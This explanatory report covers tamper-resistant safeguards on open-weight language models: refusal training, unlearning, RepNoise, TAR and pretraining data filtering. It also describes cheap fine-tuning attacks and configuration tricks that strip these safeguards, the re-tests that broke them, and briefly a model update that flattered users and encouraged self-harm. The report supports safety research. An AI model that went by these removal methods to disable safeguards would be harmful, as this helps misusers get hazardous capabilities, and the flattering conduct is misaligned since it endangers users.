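# Can safeguards on open-weight AI models survive fine-tuning, and could they be found in time?

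## What a tamper-resistant safeguard is and how its strength is measured

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. People often call such models "open source", though most of their developers do not release the training data or training process, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Developers usually train these models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as building a biological weapon, and some also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Anyone with the parameters can train the model further and undo these safeguards. The problem has become more urgent as open-weight models have come within several months of the best closed ones, a lag cited by Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) in *TamperBench*, a toolkit for attacking and testing protected models.

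A tamper-resistant safeguard is one that is slow or expensive to remove. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), an early attempt to build one, aimed for a safeguard that attacks cannot easily remove, in a model that keeps its general abilities. Whether anyone has an effective safeguard, or could find one in time, depends a good deal on what "effective" means and how one measures the effort an attack takes.

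### Weights, steps and filters

The parameters of a language model, also called its weights, are numbers: a few billion of them in a small model, trillions in the largest. The model reads a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and the weights determine the prediction. Pretraining sets the weights. A computer runs the model over trillions of tokens, and after each batch of text it nudges the weights in the direction that would have improved the prediction. One nudge is a step:

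θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Here θₜ stands for the weights after t steps, L for the loss (how wrong the model's predictions are), ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for the step size.

Fine-tuning applies the same training procedure to a finished model, using far less text. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own documents, or a university on a language that the original developer neglected. An attacker uses the same procedure with different text. Tampering is a broader term for any change to the weights, or to the intermediate numbers that the model computes while reading (its activations), that weakens the safeguards. Users can also do this accidentally, and Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets has eroded models' safety training.

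A company that runs a model on its own servers can also use software to screen requests and answers, and its staff can look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. These defences are separate from the weights, so someone who downloads the weights can run them without the filters. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call this trivial in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The developer cannot see it happen. Any protection that survives release therefore has to be in the weights themselves.

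### Unwilling models and unable ones

Refusal training gives a model many examples of harmful requests paired with refusals, until it declines similar requests. It does not remove what the model learned about pathogens in pretraining, so an attacker only has to change how the model responds.

Two other methods aim to leave the model without dangerous knowledge or capabilities. Pretraining data filtering removes dangerous material from the data before pretraining. Unlearning tries to remove a capability or body of knowledge after the main training run. Hossain and colleagues call safeguards that work by keeping a model ignorant "ignorance-based". In theory, these are harder to undo, because the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge, and teaching a subject may take more text than restoring a behavior.

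Tse and colleagues report that unlearning techniques, which aim to remove hazardous knowledge, have tended to obscure it while leaving it in the weights. An attacker then only has to recover the knowledge, which is easier than teaching it to the model. Filtering the training data avoids this problem because the model never learns the knowledge in the first place. But a filtered model can still read a dangerous document that a user gives it and answer questions from it, and resistance to fine-tuning doesn't prevent that.

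### The defender moves first

The developer chooses a safeguard once, before release, and tests it against the attacks it can think of. The attacker, who has the weights, then picks the method, the data and the length of training. That method may not have existed when the developer ran its tests.

Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month.

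The asymmetry has a simple mathematical form, which Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, set out. Fix an attack A, meaning a way of training on a harmful dataset, and a level of loss ε at which the attack counts as having succeeded. The recovery time is the smallest number of steps that gets there:

τ(θ; A) = the smallest t for which the expected loss L(θₜ) is at most ε

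If ε is the loss of a model that never had the safeguard, this is recovery in the strict sense: the tampered model performs as well as an unprotected one. A guarantee for the released weights θ is then a number B that holds against every attack in some specified family, so that

B ≤ the smallest τ(θ; A) over all attacks A in the family.

A safeguard's strength is the smallest number of fine-tuning steps that any attack needs to remove it. If ten attacks each need 10,000 steps and an eleventh needs 50, its strength is 50 steps. A defender who tests only the first ten learns very little about the safeguard's strength.

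People who want a model without safeguards do not have to remove the safeguards themselves. Tse and colleagues sort possible attackers into four groups: ordinary users who rely on tools made by others, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams able to retrain a whole model, and well-resourced actors whose means are comparable to the developer's. A team from one of the upper groups can publish an unsafe copy, and ordinary users can download it. This makes it much less reassuring that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) put the number of models on Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models, that were explicitly fine-tuned to lack safeguards at about 7,000. The relevant budget is therefore that of the best-equipped person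 willing to share the result, which may be far above that of the typical misuser.

### What counts as a successful attack

Careless training can damage a model so badly that it complies with any request but gives worthless answers. A test that measured only compliance would record this as a broken safeguard.

For this reason Hossain and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model complies with more unsafe requests and largely keeps its general ability. In their main results, the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, may fall by at most 10 per cent of its original value. When they removed this limit, their search found models that scored as very harmful but may have been too damaged to give practical help.

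That criterion suits refusal training, where the model had the knowledge all along. For filtering and unlearning, the tester also has to find out whether the knowledge has come back. This requires an unprotected model for comparison and a set of questions to approximate the dangerous ability. The approximation is imperfect, because a model that does well on multiple-choice questions about virology may not help someone in a laboratory.

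Defences also have to pass more than one test. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) scores its method on resistance to harmful fine-tuning, on retained ability, and on how well the protected model still learns harmless tasks. The third measure matters because people download open weights largely to adapt them. A model that resisted all further training would score well on the first measure but be of little use to them. The paper reports a clear trade-off between stronger resistance and overall performance, and claims only that its method slows harmful fine-tuning, not that it prevents it.

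### Steps, tokens, operations, dollars

Researchers most often report tamper resistance in training steps, which are easy to count but hard to compare. One step can cover a handful of examples or thousands, and a step takes more compute on a large model than on a small one. Some tampering edits the weights or activations directly and involves no training steps.

Counting the training steps an attack needs can also overstate a safeguard's strength, because many different settings of the weights produce exactly the same outputs but respond to training at different speeds. Rosati and colleagues took a model with no data filtering and rewrote its weights in an equivalent form. The model's behaviour and knowledge did not change, but a fixed attack now took 225 steps to reach a given accuracy, up from 125. An attacker does not have to leave the weights in this slower form.

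Counting tokens corrects for batch size, and counting computing operations also corrects for model size. Converting the result to dollars makes it comparable with an attacker's budget. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, works through an example from *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study of pretraining data filtering. Models of about 7 billion weights withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the attack takes 6 × 7 billion × 300 million, or roughly 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. The essay estimates that this costs about $200.

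Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is a smaller obstacle than it sounds, because it costs only two hundred dollars. Casper and colleagues likewise note that an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. On a model ten times as large, the same number of steps over the same amount of text would cost about ten times as much, which a great many people could still afford.

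However, a computing bill doesn't account for data, failed runs or skill. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much the need to obtain training data could hold an attacker back. Hossain and colleagues give each attack forty tries at finding good settings for each model. An attacker who needed all forty would pay for forty times as many runs as someone who copied the winning settings from a public post. The Forum essay describes skill as a fragile barrier now that AI agents can do more and more of the engineering.

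An attacker may also have practical work to do after the model answers. For a biological weapon, according to the same essay, the other production costs may stop more attackers who lack money than the computing cost does, and people who can pay for laboratory work may not be deterred by a $10,000 bill for removing a safeguard. If so, a safeguard that costs this much to remove mostly stops people who would have failed anyway. Where the harm needs no laboratory, as with abusive images, computing makes up much more of the total cost, so the safeguard matters more.

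For most models, developers have published little evidence of how hard it is to remove their safeguards. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most met none. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release.

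### Three things "effective" can mean

Casper and colleagues hold that no safeguard can meet the strictest standard, which is that nobody can ever remove it. They say that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes the safeguards of any model, so practical techniques "can only hope to make harmful forms of fine-tuning sufficiently onerous". They give no proof, but one argument for the claim is that an attacker with the original developer's computing power, and with data that covers the dangerous subject, could discard the downloaded weights and train a new model, which no property of the old weights can prevent. The remaining dispute is over how well a safeguard holds up against people with limited resources.

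A more modest standard is that removing a safeguard should take about as much effort as training a new model. Tse and colleagues similarly describe the goal of tamper-resistant training as making removal take effort closer to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning. A safeguard could hardly do better, since nobody would put more effort into stripping a model than into building one. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) formalizes a related idea. Under its definition, a model is immunized only if learning the harmful task from the model's internal features is harder than learning it from the raw data, and the model stays competitive at its original task. The paper studies a setting far simpler than a language model, in which the attacker trains one linear layer on top of a linear model.

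On the third reading, a safeguard is effective if its circumvention cost (the money or computing needed to reach recovery) stays above a given attacker's budget for a given length of time, such as above $10,000 for three years. The time until the cost drops below that budget is the protection period. The Forum essay favours this reading and treats safeguards as a way to delay attackers until other defences are in place.

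A safeguard can pass on the second reading and fail on the third, or the reverse. Suppose a small specialised model costs $5,000 to train. A safeguard on it could be as strong as the second reading requires and still not stop an attacker with $10,000. Now suppose a large model costs $100 million to train and its safeguard costs $100,000 to remove. The safeguard clearly fails on the second reading, because removing it costs a thousandth as much as training the model, but today it would stop the attacker with $10,000. How long it would keep doing so depends on how fast the cost of an attack falls. A safeguard that takes researchers years to find will face lower attack costs from the day it is first used.

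## 2022 to early 2025: the first defences and the first independent re-tests

### What it cost to remove refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured how much fine-tuning it takes to undo refusal training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune on its servers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that the two companies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade the answers. Ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful instruction. A hundred or fewer were enough for Llama 2, whereas safety training uses thousands or millions of examples.

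Both models then complied with requests that were not among the examples. A hundred examples can't teach a model much about eleven kinds of harm, so the models must already have had the knowledge. Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets weakened the refusals, though less. They suggest that a model may forget its safety training while learning something else, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with training for refusal.

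In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish did the same to a model ten times as large, which was the most capable open-weight model when it was released. They used a single GPU (the kind of chip that runs most AI models) and spent less than $200, including the cost of making the training data. The model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests before fine-tuning and 5 afterwards. It stayed as useful as before, with its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, going from 62 to 63 per cent.

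By July 2024, removing the refusals of Llama 3 70B cost less than $2.50, for 45 minutes of computing, according to *Badllama 3* (2024). Part of the drop from $200 is due to different accounting, since Lermen and colleagues included the cost of making the dataset, while the later figure covers only rented computing. But the computing needed also fell steeply, from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The changes fit in a file of under 100 megabytes that other people can add to their own copies of the model.

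### Starting weights that are bad to start from

In *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues had already proposed public models that would still do their intended job but would take more computing, data and talent to adapt to a harmful one. They offered this as a supplement to licences and access restrictions because they thought no single measure would prevent harmful use.

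According to *Self-Destructing Models*, the obvious defence, training the model to do badly at the harmful task, does little to make it harder to adapt to that task. A model can be very bad at a task and still need only a few steps of fine-tuning to become good at it. An attacker cares about how quickly the model improves, so the defender has to train it to improve slowly.

Henderson and colleagues did this with meta-learning, a family of methods that train a model's starting weights based on how the model turns out after later fine-tuning. Developers normally use it to make models learn new tasks quickly. Here they simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjust the starting weights so that the attacker does badly. Henderson and colleagues built the method for small BERT-style models, which fill in gaps in a text rather than write continuations. Lermen and colleagues doubted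 that it would work on general language models such as Llama 2, and noted that it needed a lot of computing power.

*Representation Noising*, usually shortened to RepNoise, avoids the simulation and goes after what the model computes internally. Each layer of a model passes its activations, also called representations, on to the next. Even if the model's final answer is useless, the representations in the middle layers may still hold everything needed for a good one, and a short fine-tuning run can reconnect them. *Representation Noising* (2024) therefore aims to remove the information about harmful text across the layers. The training loss has three parts:

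L = L(harmless text) − α · L(harmful text) + β · L(noise)

Training minimises L. The first term keeps the model good at predicting harmless text. The second has a minus sign, so it rewards bad predictions on harmful text. The third measures how far the representations of harmful text are from random noise, so minimising it pushes them towards noise. The constants α and β set the balance between the terms. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the training works layer by layer so that the suppression extends through the full depth of the model.

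Rosati, Wehner and colleagues developed RepNoise and reported that a Llama 2 model protected with it still refused over 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. They acknowledged that more aggressive fine-tuning could break the defence.

### TAR: simulated attacks inside the training loop

The most ambitious defence of this period was TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues published in August 2024 in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. TAR applied the simulated-attacker idea to a modern language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It mainly aimed to stop the model from answering expert questions related to biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

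In the first of TAR's two stages, the developer adds a safeguard that doesn't need to resist tampering. For dangerous knowledge, this is Random Mapping, a relative of RepNoise. It assigns a fixed random vector to each token and trains the model to produce those vectors whenever it reads text on the forbidden subject.

The second stage consists of two nested loops. In the inner loop, the developer simulates an attack by fine-tuning the current model on dangerous text for 64 steps, then checks how well the attacked model predicts other text on the same subject. In the outer loop, the developer goes back to the weights from before the attack and changes them slightly, in a direction that should make the attack less successful. The next round starts from these changed weights. The biosecurity model went through 750 rounds, with six kinds of simulated attack.

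Written as a formula, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E for the average over the kinds of attack. L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is high when the attack has worked. The second term protects ordinary ability:

L_retain(θ) = E[ L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h₀(x)‖² ]

L_LM is the usual prediction loss on harmless text x. The other term is the squared distance between the model's current internal activations, h_θ(x), and its activations at the start of the second stage, h₀(x). This term stops the model from drifting on text unrelated to weapons. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much resistance counts relative to ordinary ability, and Tamirisa and colleagues used 4 and 1 for biosecurity.

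The first term is hard to optimise because the developer needs to know how a small change in the starting weights, θ, would alter the outcome of a 64-step attack. Calculating this exactly for billions of weights takes far too much computation. TAR instead approximates the attack as a fixed shift, attack(θ) = θ + δ, and assumes that δ would stay the same if θ changed a little. It can then take the change in the weights that would worsen the attacked model and apply it directly to the unattacked one. TAR also saves computation by checking several points along each simulated attack, so that one long attack serves as several shorter ones too.

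The choice of L_TR made a large difference. *Self-Destructing Models* had reversed the sign of the attacker's loss, which rewards the defender for making that loss as high as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the attacker's loss rise sharply for the first few steps, after which it fell again. They switched to entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability across possible next tokens. Entropy is highest when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely, and for Llama 3, with 128,256 tokens, the maximum is ln(128,256) ≈ 11.8. Rewarding high entropy after the attack kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated run.

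### What TAR resisted, and what it gave up

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the finished models with up to 28 fine-tuning attacks, which differed in data, length and training method. Most ran for 1,000 steps and a few for 5,000, compared with 64 for the simulated attacks. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25 per cent. The questions cover expert knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge but not itself dangerous.

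The table gives their original results in per cent, next to those of RMU, an earlier unlearning method that also scrambles internal representations. Scores after attack are averages over all the attacks. General ability is the score on the parts of MMLU that don't overlap with the restricted subject.

| Subject | Unprotected model | RMU, before → after attack | TAR, before → after attack | General ability, unprotected → TAR |
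|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 31.2 → 57.7 | 24.0 → 31.3 | 67.3 → 54.9 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 27.5 → 44.6 | 29.2 → 27.6 | 68.2 → 57.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 → 39.9 | 26.3 → 29.5 | 68.2 → 55.8 |

On these averages, TAR withstood the attacks and RMU did not. In one attack on LLMU, another unlearning method, the attacker's loss fell to the level that indicated recovery in under 20 steps, while against TAR it never went below 7 in 1,000 steps. The paper's main claim was that TAR resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

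Two of the 28 attacks broke the biosecurity safeguard. Both used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, one of the most common ways to fine-tune a model, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Tamirisa and colleagues reported this and expected that a later version could easily fix it. They had some reason to, because an earlier version had failed against a particular kind of attack, and adding that kind to the simulated attacks cut the model's score after such an attack from 58.7 to 29.7 per cent. But adding attacks this way only helps with weaknesses that somebody finds before release.

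The defence lowered general ability by 10 to 12 points, which is a lot for a developer competing on such scores. Changing λ₁ shifts the balance between the two terms of the formula. Lowering it from 4 to 1 raised the biosecurity model's score on the general questions from 54.7 to 62.5 per cent, but also raised its score on the dangerous questions after attack from 35.2 to 39.9.

People could still adapt the model for some harmless purposes. Fine-tuning on economics texts raised its economics score by five points and left its biosecurity score almost unchanged. But where TAR withstood an attack, the attacked model also did badly on general questions. Tamirisa and colleagues found this acceptable because they considered the attacker responsible for keeping the model useful. They conceded that the same damage could affect an honest user whose data happened to include some of the forbidden subject.

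A version of TAR for refusals did much less. After five attacks, 63.9 per cent of harmful requests got through, compared with 72.5 per cent for the same model with ordinary refusal training. The RepNoise model did no better than ordinary refusal training, at 74.5 per cent, but the comparison is rough because it was built on an older Llama model.

### The re-test of December 2024

Up to this point, the evidence for each defence came mostly from the people who had built it. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), from Princeton and Google, attacked the protected models that the RepNoise and TAR teams had released. Their paper, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first appeared in December 2024, and Henderson, who had proposed self-destructing models, was a co-author. They picked RepNoise and TAR because the developers of both had stated clearly which attacks their defence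 was meant to withstand, and they largely limited their tests to those attacks. For TAR, they tested only the version that restricts knowledge.

Qi and colleagues first repeated the original attacks on RepNoise with the same code, but shuffled the training examples and ran each attack five times. Fine-tuning normally presents examples in random order, and the order affects the result, but the original code always used the same order. The published results fell within the range they observed. However, in two of the three settings they tried, the worst of the five runs left the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one.

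TAR failed in the same way. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks on the biosecurity model. Two had reportedly failed completely, and the third had brought the score back to about 45 per cent. When each attack was run five times, all three brought the score above 60 per cent at least once, compared with about 70 per cent for the unprotected model. An attacker can repeat a run until one works, so a defence that holds in four runs out of five only raises the average number of runs needed to five.

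They then replaced the defenders' training software with a widely used public library, and the attacks became more reliable against both defences. For RepNoise, this was partly because a mistake in the original code had made the simulated attacker learn to predict meaningless filler as well as answers. They also found that 75 per cent of the questions in the RepNoise test had appeared in the data used for training and attack.

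Small changes to the training configuration also mattered, and for TAR the researchers could explain why. When someone fine-tuned the protected model, the first few updates were very large, the loss rose sharply, and the model often never recovered. A run configured to avoid this instability brought the loss smoothly down to zero and restored most of the dangerous knowledge every time. So TAR seems to have worked, at least in part, by making the start of training unstable. Tamirisa and colleagues had seen similar behaviour with their first choice of loss and had tried to train it away. Such instability isn't much of an obstacle, because keeping a training run stable is routine engineering.

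These attacks cost little. Qi and colleagues estimate that their attacks on TAR took between 4.4 × 10¹⁷ and 2.5 × 10¹⁸ computing operations. At the price of computing implied by the Forum essay's $200 estimate, those attacks would cost roughly $7 to $40 per run, and the attacks on RepNoise would cost a dollar or two at most.

The re-test also found side effects that the original tests had missed. The latest TAR model solved 4.8 per cent of a set of primary-school arithmetic problems, down from 74.4 per cent before the safeguard. Its score on a programming test fell from 54.7 to 21.1 per cent. It often answered harmless questions, such as what microbiology is, with gibberish. On a test of other kinds of harmful request, it complied with 32.2 per cent, compared with 22.2 per cent for the unprotected model. Its 11-point loss on MMLU had greatly understated the damage, probably because MMLU's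 multiple-choice questions only require a model to pick a letter, while arithmetic and programming require it to write something coherent.

### The advice, and the reply from the TAR team

Qi and colleagues accept that RepNoise and TAR may make attacks harder in some cases, and that protection against accidental damage by honest users would be useful in itself. They object to claims that go further than the tests behind them. Such claims mattered outside the field because draft guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, had begun to suggest durable safeguards as a way to manage the risks of open-weight models.

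They compare a good claim about a safeguard to the rating of a safe. A safe with the American TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, but the rating doesn't mean that the safe can't be opened. A developer should likewise say which changes to the weights a safeguard is meant to survive, and then try hard to break it with changes in that range. This means repeating every attack with different random orders, using well-tested attack software, designing attacks around the particular defence, and checking a wide range of the model's abilities for damage.

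They also want the worst result reported rather than the average. Of the 28 attacks in TAR's biosecurity tests, 20 were variations on the same kind of fine-tuning with the same data. Only two attacks reliably broke the safeguard, too few to move the average much. Adding more weak attacks also improves the average without making the safeguard any stronger.

Tamirisa and colleagues accepted much of the criticism in a revised version of their paper. They traced the missing randomness to the public library they had used, which ignored the random orders they had requested. As a result, every order in their test attacks had also occurred in the simulated attacks used to train the model. After correcting this, they also found that TAR's resistance varied from run to run at 1,000 steps, but they maintain that it holds consistently for 500.

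They had also found that the supposedly harmless data used to train TAR contained a good deal of the forbidden subject. This explained another of the re-test's findings, that the first TAR model scored at chance on bare multiple-choice questions but above 45 per cent when the same questions were put in an ordinary chat format. A model trained on the cleaned data no longer had this weakness, but it was the one that produced gibberish about microbiology.

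The corrected biosecurity results come from 26 attacks of 500 steps, each run three times. The average score after attack is 35.2 per cent, still far below the unprotected model's 70.5. Tamirisa and colleagues stress that resisting 500 steps after training against only 64 is a real gain over earlier methods, and they found that longer simulated attacks made the resistance last longer. That is fair, but they averaged over the repeated runs and the attacks, whereas Qi and colleagues had asked for the worst case, and the runs configured for stability had recovered the knowledge without notable extra computing. The claim had also shrunk from 5,000 steps to 500. Tamirisa and colleagues state in the revised paper that attackers can eventually get around tamper resistance, which only raises their initial costs. Tests in 2026 scored TAR again, alongside many other defences.

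### Whether unlearning deletes anything

When a model regains a dangerous ability after fine-tuning, the attacker's data may have taught it the subject again, or the knowledge may have been in the weights all along. In the second case, an attacker may not need data on the subject.

The RMU scores in the table can't settle this. The attacks closed about two thirds of the gap between the RMU model's biosecurity score and the unprotected model's, but many of the attacks used biology texts, from which the model could have learned new information.

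If a model has really lost some knowledge, training it on data without that knowledge should not bring it back. Qi and colleagues used this as a test. They fine-tuned the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples, and it largely went back to answering harmful questions. They then fine-tuned the TAR model on text that the defence was designed to leave alone, and it regained most of its score on the biosecurity questions. The TAR result is slightly weaker evidence, because that text came from a collection selected for its relevance to biology, although the parts nearest to the dangerous subject had been taken out. It is still hard to see how the model could have learned specialised facts about pathogens from what remained. Qi and colleagues advise against using words like "unlearning" for methods that have not passed such a test, and mention that Łucki and colleagues found much the same for other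 unlearning methods in 2024.

Deeb and Roger built a more careful version of the test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They split a set of facts that a model had supposedly unlearned into two halves, chosen so that knowing one would not help in guessing the other. They then fine-tuned the model on one half and tested it on the other, so any improvement must have come from information still in the weights. For facts learned in pretraining, this recovered 88 per cent of the accuracy the model had before unlearning, across the methods they tried. Facts that researchers had added by fine-tuning and then removed were harder to recover, so tests that plant artificial facts, though convenient, may make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

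In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues tested leading unlearning methods against eleven kinds of attack, five that only change what the user types and six that tamper with the model itself. Sixteen steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo the best of the methods. They also found that a model's resistance to tampering gives a conservative estimate of its resistance to text-only attacks, which makes tampering a useful test even for developers who never publish their weights.

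Sixteen fine-tuning steps are too few to teach a model a technical subject, so this result fits Deeb and Roger's finding that most of the knowledge was still in the model after unlearning. It also explains why unlearning had protected models only slightly better than refusal training, and it strengthens the case for filtering the data before pretraining.

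## 2025: leaving dangerous material out of the training data

### Why missing knowledge should be harder to restore

Refusal training and most unlearning leave the dangerous knowledge in the model, so an attacker has very little to teach it. In 2023, Jain and colleagues described fine-tuning as usually adding a thin "wrapper" around abilities that stay in the model, and found that a little more training could revive them.

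If a model's training data left out a subject, fine-tuning can add only what the attacker's text contains and what can be inferred from it. Specialised facts are hard to infer from one another. For example, knowing the incubation period of one virus is little help in guessing that of another. Only experiments can show how much training it takes to supply the missing knowledge. A filtered model still has plenty of general biology knowledge to build on, and Rosati and colleagues later proved that removing information does not by itself guarantee slow recovery.

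Such experiments are expensive because researchers have to pretrain two models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data for comparison. In 2025 Lee and colleagues got encouraging results with models of up to 500 million weights and attacks of up to 500 steps. That August, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reported on models more than ten times as large and attacks twenty times as long.

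### How the filter worked

The *Deep Ignorance* team came from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the University of Oxford. Each of their models had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages. The last 50 billion, used in a stage called annealing, came from a mixture with more scientific papers and exam-style questions. The team wanted to keep the models from learning the biology that the WMDP questions cover.

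The training data included about 410 million web pages, so the first stage of the filter had to use little compute per document. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on the subject being filtered out. The team kept a term only if at least 40 per cent of its appearances in their collection of biology papers were in those 15,231, which left a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Any document containing fewer than two of these terms passed without further review, as about 92 per cent of the web pages did.

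In the second stage, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents estimated the probability that each flagged document belonged to the forbidden subject. The team removed any document with an estimated probability above about 1 per cent.

They tested two main versions of the filter. The strong filter skipped the second stage and removed everything the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42 per cent of the web pages and 9.36 per cent of the annealing documents. The weak filter did the same for the web pages but used both stages on the annealing documents, and removed 4.96 per cent of those.

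Both versions removed far more than they needed to. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the blocklist caught 98 per cent of the documents on the forbidden subject, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were on that subject. The list includes terms such as "memory B cells" and "inactivated vaccine", so the strong filter must have removed a good deal of ordinary medicine. O'Brien and colleagues regard this imprecision as an engineering problem that better classifiers can reduce. Later work has tried removing single tokens instead of whole documents. Even with both stages applied to all the data, filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing operations used in pretraining.

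### What the filtered models knew

The WMDP biology questions were a poor test in their original form. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Three other language models scored between 50 and 55 per cent when shown only the answers. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three had guessed correctly and kept the other 868. They also made a harder version, known as a cloze test, in which the model is given one answer at a time and the answer it rates most likely counts as its choice.

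The table gives the scores before any attack, in per cent. The four general tests are MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading comprehension.

| Test | Unfiltered model | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Biology, cloze | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

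With the strong filter, the model scored at chance on the cloze test. Multiple-choice scores stayed about ten points above chance, though some of that margin may reflect skill at eliminating options. To check whether the filtered models did badly only because the filter had removed exam-style text, the team gave a filtered and an unfiltered model extra training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points, and the gap between them remained.

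The effect of filtering on general ability was small enough to be chance variation between training runs, whereas TAR had lowered scores by 10 to 12 points. The four general tests require only a choice or a single word, so they could miss the kind of damage that Qi and colleagues found in models trained with TAR, which often wrote gibberish. There is less reason to expect such damage from filtering, because it only changes the text the model learns from.

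A more serious reservation is that the unfiltered model also had little knowledge of biology. To save money, the team stopped training it once it scored 50 per cent on the full set of biology questions. Its final score was 53 per cent, compared with 72 for Llama 3.1 8B, a widely used model of similar size. On the cloze test, the unfiltered model scored only about 11 points above chance, so there was little knowledge for the filter to prevent. The experiment doesn't show whether the same filter would keep a much stronger model's scores equally low.

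### Ten thousand steps

The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the forbidden subject. This data was close to ideal for an attacker, since it included papers used to write the WMDP test questions.

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues ran the same attacks on unfiltered models with defences added after training. One defence was circuit breaking, which trains the model so that text on the forbidden subject pushes its activations in an unrelated direction. The other combined circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, which teaches the model to resist changes to its activations that are chosen to bring out the unwanted answers. Che and colleagues had found circuit breaking to be the most tamper-resistant method they tested. O'Brien and colleagues left out TAR because training it was expensive and easily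 went wrong, and because earlier re-tests had found that it could be broken and that it damaged the model.

Before any fine-tuning, circuit breaking and filtering worked about equally well. Circuit breaking gave slightly lower scores on the multiple-choice biology questions, and filtering gave slightly lower scores on the cloze test. Under fine-tuning, filtering did better by more than an order of magnitude, according to O'Brien and colleagues. Casper, who led the attacks, later put the advantage at about ten times. The longest attack O'Brien and colleagues found in comparable earlier work was 3,000 steps. The conference version of *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) has the same main results.

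The best support for the idea behind filtering came from a weaker attack, in which the team fine-tuned the models on encyclopaedia text unrelated to the forbidden biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, so the models that relied on it must still have contained the knowledge. The filtered models' biology scores didn't change. RepNoise and TAR had failed this kind of test.

However, O'Brien and colleagues report the average and spread of their fine-tuning results over four runs, not the worst case that Qi and colleagues had asked for. They also acknowledge that other attacks could probably draw more out of their models than the ones they tried. They found one attack, which disturbed the activations without any fine-tuning, "surprisingly effective" on the multiple-choice questions, though not on the cloze test. They suspect that it made the model better at multiple-choice exams in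 general.

The researchers also tried teaching the models falsehoods. They had another model rewrite papers on the excluded subject with wrong information, and added the results to the annealing data. This seemed to slow later fine-tuning a little on one test. On others it raised the biology scores, possibly because even false text about biology made the models more familiar with the subject's vocabulary. Filtering alone did about as well as filtering combined with the false papers.

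### Fifty dollars or two hundred

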